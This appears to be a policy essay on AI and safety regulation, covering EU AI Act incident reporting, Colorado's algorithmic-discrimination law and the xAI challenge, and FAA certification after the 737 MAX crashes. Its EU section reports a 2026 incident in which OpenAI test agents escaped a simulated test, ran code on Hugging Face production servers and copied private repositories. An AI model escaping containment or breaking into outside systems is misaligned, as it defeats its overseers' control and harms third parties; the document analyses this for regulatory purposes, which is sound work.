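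A provider can rely on the Code to show how it complied, but the Commission can still find the provider's criteria inadequate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity.

### Was the attack a serious incident?

Nobody died or fell ill because of the attack on Hugging Face, and it did not clearly disrupt critical infrastructure. Even if a court counted a model-sharing platform as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face cut the agents off within days, so any disruption would be hard to call irreversible.

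It is less clear whether the breach caused serious harm to property. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But copying a repository leaves the original intact, and the Act doesn't specify whether data counts as property or how large a loss must be to count as serious.

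The Commission has a better argument under the item on fundamental rights. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and EU law requires companies to keep such data secure. If the customer datasets that the agents accessed included personal data about Europeans, the attack may have led to an infringement of that law. The definition does not require the AI provider itself to have committed the infringement.

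The Code is clearer. Under it, a provider should submit an initial report within five days of learning that its model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July. But a voluntary code cannot broaden a legal definition, so OpenAI could accept that the Code called for a report and still deny that the Act required one.

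OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report even here. A cautious provider has some reason to file one anyway, since the Commission has published a template for incidents involving these models and says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

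A company may judge a less prominent case differently. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

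Official guidance has not closed this gap. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covered high-risk systems and expressly excluded general-purpose models with systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* also criticizes the draft for assuming a single agent, a single occurrence and a simple chain of cause and effect. The attack on Hugging Face fits none of these assumptions. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover such an event, so the Commission could fix this problem without new legislation.

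### Does the Act cover internal tests?

The duty to report depends on whether the Act applies to the models, and two provisions suggest that it may not. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A provider places a model on the market when, as part of its business, it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU.

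Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that these definitions leave a gap because the duties on testing, security and incident reporting begin only when a model reaches the market. The approach comes from product safety law, under which manufacturers can experiment in their own laboratories and regulators protect buyers. It works for products that cannot leave the laboratory by themselves, such as toasters.

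The argument for exemption is strongest for the research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release. It is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model behind the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only the prototype as unreleased. If OpenAI was already supplying Sol in the EU, its tests of Sol did not take place "prior to" the model being placed on the market. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version it did not sell, because it had removed many of Sol's safeguards, but those safeguards are separate from the model, and the Act regulates the model itself.

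Even the prototype may not be entirely out of reach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they keep it in-house. Four parts of the EU's texts could support this view:

- **Article 55:** Providers must assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.
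- **The notification rule:** A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, which may be before training ends.
- **The Commission's guidelines of July 2025:** These clarify when a provider places a model on the EU market, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes. They treat the provider's later development work as part of the same model's life, starting from the main pre-training run. If OpenAI built the prototype from the same run as a released model, the two might legally be one model.
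- **Recital 97:** The duties should not apply to a provider's own model in "purely internal processes", so long as these are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A break-in that exposed customers' personal data would arguably fail the second condition.

None of these arguments is decisive. The first two show that some duties concern the period before release, but a court could read those duties as applying only to models that a provider later puts on the market. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, and a recital helps judges interpret the law but cannot override its articles.

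Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but OpenAI's test does not fit the Act's definition of that term. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, whereas OpenAI was running a simulated test from which the agents escaped into the real world.

The issue predates the attack. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways to read the Act as covering models that companies use only internally, and the objections to each. It finds the exception for scientific research particularly complex. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A commercial developer that tests its models to decide how to release them would struggle to meet that condition, so OpenAI would probably rely more on Article 2(8).

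The Commission's best case would be about the models OpenAI already sells. OpenAI had to assess the systemic risks of those models, and a July test in which agents running partly on Sol escaped and attacked other companies is evidence about how well it had done so. The Commission then wouldn't need to prove that the Act governed the prototype. This approach would fail for a company that tested only unreleased models, where public oversight would be most useful.

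California's SB 53 has the opposite gap. It covers internal use, but its harm threshold is too high to include an attack like this one. A law that combined SB 53's coverage of internal use with the Code's definition of a reportable breach would have covered the attack.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack ended. By early September Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed that it was asking selected developers for information about security, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She did not name the developers.

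Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, Virkkunen described the requests to the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission had convened for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

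Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, because the Act concerns systemic risks at EU level. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Lawyers had questioned that interpretation in October.

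If the Commission goes ahead, it will have far stronger powers than California's emergency office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the same access to a model that the provider's own employees have, and to make the provider switch off logging of what the Commission's evaluators do. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, though that would do little about a dangerous internal test of a model that isn't on the market.

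The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, far more than under SB 53. But OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot punish it for what happened in July. The duties on providers had applied since August 2025, but the power to fine them began only after the attack. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on failures that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that OpenAI had still not corrected.

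### What the EU changed in July 2026

The EU amended the Act on 8 July, just before the attack. The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. They left the definitions of "systemic risk" and "serious incident" unchanged, along with the research exemptions.

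The legislature did add one specific failure state when it prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design.

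An engineer can apply this provision more easily than the term "systemic risk". The legislature specified what must not happen, and used foreseeability and reasonable care only to decide when the provider is responsible. The word "reproducible" also makes part of the test empirical, because a regulator can repeat a request and count how often the safeguards fail. The test still requires some judgment, because safeguards are acceptable under the recitals if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output.

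Legislators could ban agents from breaking into other people's computers, much as they banned intimate images. This behaviour can be reproducible too, since Sol often tried to get into surrounding systems when OpenAI later ran a test based on the July attack. But the ban on intimate images applies to providers only when they market a system or put it into service, and a ban on break-ins would also have to apply during testing.

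## Colorado's AI Act: "reasonable care" challenged as too vague

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images specifies an outcome to avoid and requires providers to have reasonable safeguards against it. Colorado had based an entire statute on the same approach two years earlier. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law, arguing in part that nobody could tell what it required. The legislature replaced the law five weeks later, before any court had ruled on the challenge.

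### The definition and the duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that arises from using an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. It lists 12 characteristics, including race, age, disability and limited proficiency in English, and adds any others that state or federal law protects. In discrimination law, "treatment" usually means handling people differently because of such a characteristic, and "impact" means applying the same criteria to everyone in a way that disadvantages one group.

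The definition excludes a company's tests of its own system for bias. It also excludes the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The duty of care covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses that deployed their systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. A developer had to consider only the uses it intended and contracted for.

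As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) counted a system as discriminating if it "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. In control engineering terms, that wording put part of the unsafe set into the failure set. The enacted law counted only actual discrimination as the harm and dealt with risk through the duty of care.

The law also gave companies more guidance in advance than most defendants in negligence cases get. If they met its specific requirements and any rules the attorney general wrote, a court would presume that they had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. For most deployers, the requirements included a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments.

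### Measuring discrimination

To turn this definition into a failure set, an engineer could start with a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under it, a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The margin function would be the group's rate divided by the highest rate, minus 0.8.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job that involves heavy lifting, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women can do it. A screening tool that makes no mistakes passes exactly those 100 people. The ratio is 40 / 60, or 0.67, so the margin is −0.13 and the tool fails. But the employer may have broken no law, because federal employment law lets it defend the test by showing that the job requires the lifting, unless an equally effective test excludes fewer women.

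So whether a result is "unlawful" depends on facts about the job that don't appear in the tool's output. The failure can't be seen in any single decision either, because the tool assessed each of the 60 rejected women correctly. A developer can measure the ratio before release, but whether a low ratio is unlawful may depend on an employer it has never dealt with.

### The lawsuit and the stay

Many of the law's critics were Colorado Democrats. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed it, and KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that he and five other leading Democrats later pressed the legislature to delay it. One of them was the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who alone could enforce the law. The legislature moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026 but made no other changes to it.

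xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) from xAI makes several constitutional claims, of which vagueness is only one:

- **Vagueness:** The law does not give companies fair notice of what it requires.
- **Free speech:** The law would force xAI to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, and to make disclosures it disagrees with.
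- **Equal protection:** By exempting efforts to increase diversity, the law favours one kind of discrimination over another.
- **Interstate commerce:** The law regulates business outside Colorado whenever a decision affects a Colorado resident.

On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint relies only on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The department objects to the diversity exemption and argues that liability for unequal impact compels companies to discriminate. In the warehouse example, an employer who wanted to reach 80% without changing the job would have to pass eight women who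 can't do the lifting or reject ten men who can.

Clearer wording would not answer that argument. If a statute made 80% a binding rule, companies would know exactly what it required, but the Justice Department would probably object to it more strongly. Clearer wording would not answer the speech claim either, since a precise order to change what Grok writes is still an order about speech. Vagueness is the only claim that the legislature or the attorney general could answer by explaining what the law requires.

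No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case at both sides' request. His *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred Weiser from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the attorney general adopting final rules. Chung reasoned that a pause would save money and harm nobody, and he did not assess the strength of xAI's case.

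### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The vagueness doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A law is void if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil business regulation than in criminal law, and less in laws that restrict speech.

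Courts often uphold open-ended standards against claims that they are too vague. In Nash v. United States (1913), businessmen in the turpentine trade faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law. The Supreme Court had recently read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, and the defendants argued that nobody could know in advance what a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument, pointing out that people often have to judge a matter of degree correctly or face punishment. For example, someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the act would have seemed in light of ordinary experience. The Court upheld the statute but overturned the convictions for a different reason.

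In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Court struck down a clause in a law that set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegally possessing a gun after three violent felonies. The clause counted as a violent felony any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Under the Court's earlier decisions, a judge applying the clause had to ignore what the defendant had actually done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime, and estimate how risky that was. The Court had tried several times to explain how to do this and had failed. But it also wrote, citing Nash, that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

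Colorado's duty of care looks more like the law in Nash when the attorney general sues over a hiring tool that has already rejected people, because a court can examine the tool, the applicants and what the developer did. The duty is closer to the law in Johnson if the attorney general sues the developer of a general-purpose model such as Grok before anyone has identified a discriminatory decision. The court would then have to imagine a typical use of the model in hiring or lending and estimate the risk. It could still examine the actual model and the developer's precautions, whereas the judges in Johnson could not assess risk from actual facts.

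### Why reasonable care was contested here

Defendants in negligence cases rarely argue that "reasonable care" is too vague to be law. Somebody has usually been injured, and the jury decides whether the defendant should have prevented that injury. Earlier verdicts and trade customs offer some guidance, and a defendant who loses usually has to pay compensation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, also used the phrase.

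Colorado used the "reasonable care" standard differently. The attorney general could sue even if no one had been injured, and seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 1,000 loan applications as a violation, the total could reach $20 million. There were no earlier verdicts under the law and few settled customs for preventing bias in AI models. xAI also objects that the attorney general would both enforce the law and decide what it meant by writing rules. Legislatures often give agencies both powers, and rules make a law clearer once they exist, but SB 24-205 allowed Weiser to write them without requiring him to.

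One explanation for the dispute is that lawyers understand care well enough, and the main uncertainty was about the harm. The complaint partly supports this. Only one short paragraph of its vagueness claim covers "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable", and it only calls them undefined and uncertain. The complaint raises far more questions about algorithmic discrimination, including who has to perceive a "perceived" characteristic, how unlawful treatment differs from unlawful impact, and how far back "historical discrimination" goes.

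Some of these questions have familiar answers. An employer who rejects an applicant because it wrongly believes she is Muslim is acting on perceived religion. The Supreme Court has distinguished disparate treatment from disparate impact since the 1970s. The question about historical discrimination is stronger, but it concerns an exemption, so a company unsure whether it qualified could avoid the problem by not relying on the exemption.

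It is harder to tell what "unlawful" adds. If it means unlawful under some other statute, companies can look up what that statute prohibits, but SB 24-205 then prohibits no new outcome. If SB 24-205 itself made unequal impact unlawful for all 12 characteristics, companies had no case law on, for example, a lending model's impact on people with limited English.

The explanation is therefore about half right. Discrimination is a better-understood harm than xAI suggests, and care is a less settled idea in AI development than in driving or medicine. The two are also hard to separate, because a developer cannot decide how much testing is reasonable until it knows whether a ratio of 0.67 is a failure. xAI makes a related point in its commerce claim, where it asks when its efforts to rebalance a model would be enough. On vagueness alone, Colorado would probably have had the stronger case in a civil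 dispute about business conduct. xAI's chances would improve if the court treated Grok's output as speech, a question that the judge in Garcia left open for Character.AI's chatbots.

### "Materially detrimental" to a child

A California case, NetChoice v. Bonta, tests the same explanation with a less familiar harm. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 prohibits online businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they know, or have reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or well-being. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued the state's attorney general over the law.

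A federal judge blocked the whole Act in March 2025, mainly on free-speech grounds. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted much of that injunction. It kept the block on the restrictions on using children's data, agreeing that their wording was probably too vague. The injunction is temporary, so the ruling does not finally settle whether the restrictions are valid.

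Courts regularly apply "has reason to know," which is close to the foreseeability test. But no established body of law defines when a child's well-being has suffered a material detriment. California's Act also defines a child as anyone under 18, and a notification that keeps a seven-year-old awake may do nothing to a 17-year-old. Colorado's definition gave companies more guidance because it listed the protected characteristics and required the result to be unlawful. A judge could therefore consistently find California's phrase too vague and uphold Colorado's.

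### The case for a broad definition

Because of the stay, Weiser has not yet had to defend the 2024 definition in court. The argument for its breadth is that a model trained on past hiring decisions can learn to treat a postcode or an employment gap as a substitute for race or sex, even if nobody intended it to. A law that prohibited only the use of race as an input would not cover this. Civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, have therefore long argued that the law should cover a system's effects as well as its designers' intentions.

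Texas chose the narrower approach. Its law requires both intent and an adverse outcome, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). This standard is easier for a company to follow, but it probably would not cover the model that learned from postcodes.

The harm also appears in many settings. xAI cites lawsuits over software that screened job applicants, insurance claims and prospective tenants as evidence that algorithmic discrimination is a controversial subject. The variety of these cases also shows why legislators would hesitate to write a closed list of prohibited practices. The people affected have trouble complaining, since a rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved, let alone how it treated everyone else. A duty to look for discrimination in advance gives that work to the companies that hold the data. But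 because the duty is so broad, companies have to make difficult legal judgments before any court has made them.

### What the replacement dropped and kept

Polis signed the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, two weeks after its introduction. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Algorithmic discrimination" | No new definition; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
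| Duty of care | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks | None |
| Deployer's internal controls | Risk-management programme, impact assessments, annual reviews | Records kept for three years |
| Risks a developer must disclose | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, human review if technically feasible | Explanation, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
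| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" a decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |

The new law confirms that people can still sue developers and deployers under the state's existing anti-discrimination statutes, and it divides fault between the two. It also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else. It removes the separate duty to anticipate discrimination and guard against it, along with the diversity exemption that the Justice Department attacked.

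In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the law's sponsors argue that people who lose a job or a home because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes. This may help some of them sue. But an explanation of one decision will not reveal whether a tool passes women at two-thirds the rate of men, and companies now have no duty under this law to check for such a disparity.

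Much of the new law consists of rules in Kaplow's sense, such as the requirement that a company explain an adverse decision within 30 days. Which systems the law covers still depends on a standard, because a system "materially influences" a decision only if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The legislature authorised the attorney general to clarify "materially influences" with examples and presumptions.

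Business groups think Weiser's draft makes matters worse. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the draft gives the phrase a broader meaning than the statute does. Weiser's department also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw objects that it neither defined these violations nor bound itself to the promise. This repeats the earlier concern about arbitrary enforcement, although the law no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination or reasonable care. If xAI pursues its vagueness claim after the final rules are issued, it will have to base much of that claim on different wording in the law.

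## Aircraft certification: numerical limits and the Boeing 737 MAX

Colorado's first AI law required companies to take reasonable care but left them to work out how much. Aircraft regulators instead set a numerical limit, under which a failure that would destroy an airliner may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit is more exact than any of the legal tests, and airliners are extremely safe. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, although the model had passed certification.

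### Severity grades

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the US rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, which requires manufacturers to consider "failure conditions", the effects that failures or errors could have on the plane or on people. These resemble a control engineer's failure states, except that the rule tolerates the milder ones at a limited rate. The FAA's guidance to the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions into five grades. The lowest has no effect on safety and no limit on how often it may occur. The table shows the other four.

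| Grade | Typical effect | Most frequent rate allowed, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About 1 in a billion |

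Two deaths are enough for the top grade, whereas California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A single failure, however rare, must also never cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers have to assume that any one part could fail on any flight. The guidance exempts failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not happen. It calls these "not foreseeable", and manufacturers cannot use probabilities to identify them, so even this rule contains a form of the foreseeability test.

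The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The figure of one in a billion comes from non-binding guidance, and meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. In Kaplow's terms, the regulation is a standard, and the FAA uses the figure as a rule to help apply it.

Early in the design, the manufacturer's engineers grade failure conditions by asking what would happen if each of the plane's functions stopped working or worked wrongly. The FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative", so the numerical limit for each condition depends on judgment. The manufacturer then has to show that each condition is rare enough. The FAA decides whether the plane complies, but it delegates much of this checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

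### Where the billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of them resulted from the design of a plane's systems. They assumed that a plane had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

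10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit is therefore one share of a risk budget, and it depends on a guess about how many such conditions a plane has. A plane with 1,000 of them could meet the limit for each and still exceed the budget tenfold.

The FAA has kept the figure because planes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and the accident record supports this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

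### When two failures share a cause

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test a plane for that long. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the rates. Suppose that a plane will crash only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour,

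which is ten times better than the limit.

Now suppose that one in 100 of these failures has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice or a software error. The sensors then fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷. That is 1,000 times the earlier figure and 100 times the limit, although each sensor is as reliable as before. Under the FAA's guidance, failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, so the design would be unacceptable even if the shared cause were much rarer.

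To show that two parts fail independently, engineers rely mainly on separating them and analysing what could still affect both. Counting failures would take too long. To meet the limit in this example, no more than about one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause, and observing 10,000 failures of one sensor would take a billion hours of operation.

Hidden failures cause a similar problem. If the second sensor can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to 1 in 1,000 just before each check. The combined rate is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

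### How the 737 MAX passed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s that tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one angle sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly registered a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

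Boeing graded this failure "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, which took part in the inquiries into both crashes. That grade allowed the failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one and exempted it from the ban on single failures. In a fleet of 400 planes that each fly eight hours a day, a failure at the catastrophic limit would occur about once in 850 years, and one at the "major" limit would occur about once a month.

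The grade depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it without exceptional skill. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that pilots were assumed to respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

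The four-second response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no studies to support it. They cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that would cause it. A real sensor fault would also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

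Boeing then decided, in March 2016, to extend MCAS to low speeds, and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have reached the old limit in about two seconds, before Boeing expected the pilots to respond. It needed about nine seconds to reach the new limit, so the outcome depended much more on how quickly the pilots acted. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and left its grade unchanged.

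The FAA was badly placed to notice the problem. Some of the certification documents it received were never updated to describe the expansion, and information about MCAS was scattered among several of them. The FAA at first kept the review of the system's safety documents for itself, but later delegated that to Boeing too. About 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that certified planes on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepts delegation as normal practice worldwide, but it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. It also concluded that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

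Boeing's calculation was also questionable. One MCAS failure condition was graded "hazardous", with a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the system's failure rate by 1 in 1,000, the assumed probability that the plane would be flying in a certain range of conditions. This allowed the system to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers noted that this was not the industry's standard approach, and that the 1-in-1,000 factor was meant for choosing flight tests.

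### Two crashes and one sensor

On 29 October 2018, the left angle sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each push until the final few, which they did not fully correct, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On the plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after working out that the stabiliser was moving by itself and cutting the power to its motor.

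On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The pilots apparently cut the power to the stabiliser's motor too, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down. The flight data suggest the power was back on about half a minute before the plane crashed. All 157 people on board died.

The NTSB found that the three crews each responded differently, and none in the way Boeing had assumed. On each of the three flights, one faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS. If Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out the design, however reliable the sensor. Boeing gave it a lower classification, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply either.

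### What the FAA changed

The FAA kept the MAX grounded in the United States until Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The safety issues the FAA reviewed included the system's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser (FAA, 2022). The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does not activate if they disagree.

In 2020 Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification. In its 2024 guidance, which follows that law, the FAA asks manufacturers to document the pilot response times they assume and to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The second question would have mattered most for MCAS. But the FAA still does not think it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so a grade that depends on the pilots continues to rest on judgment.

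The FAA also amended the rule. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets new limits on catastrophic combinations of two failures when one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. This closes a gap, but it would not have stopped MCAS, because one failure was enough to trigger it.

### Whether the numbers could work for AI

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examines how far this approach could apply to AI. Both have long worked on the safety of critical software. They distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from requirements validation, which checks whether the safety requirements cover all the hazards. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to flawed requirements validation, with MCAS as an egregious example, and none to flawed verification. If AI is similar, gaps in the rules are a likelier cause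 of disaster than a model breaking them, and a developer that tests only whether its model follows the rules will miss those gaps.

Limits like the FAA's would work for AI models only if developers knew how a model could fail, could measure how often each failure happened, and could show which failures were independent.

An aircraft manufacturer can list failure conditions because it knows what the plane is for and who will fly it. This is partly why the FAA certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose model may end up in applications its developer has never heard of, with unknown safeguards around it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers instead work through representative applications in detail, including everyday ones, because small harms can become intolerable when millions of people use a system.

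Failure rates are easier to measure for AI models than for aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one task in a million, the developer needs about three million tasks without a failure. That is feasible, but the tasks must resemble real use, and the count starts again with each new model. Engineers understand how a sensor works and can estimate how it will behave in conditions they have not tested. Bloomfield and Rushby think black-box tests of AI models, such as having people try to provoke bad behaviour, give very low confidence by comparison.

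Attackers make the rates even less meaningful. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events a manufacturer must consider, but someone who wants a chatbot to misbehave will search for the one request in a million that works and can then keep using it.

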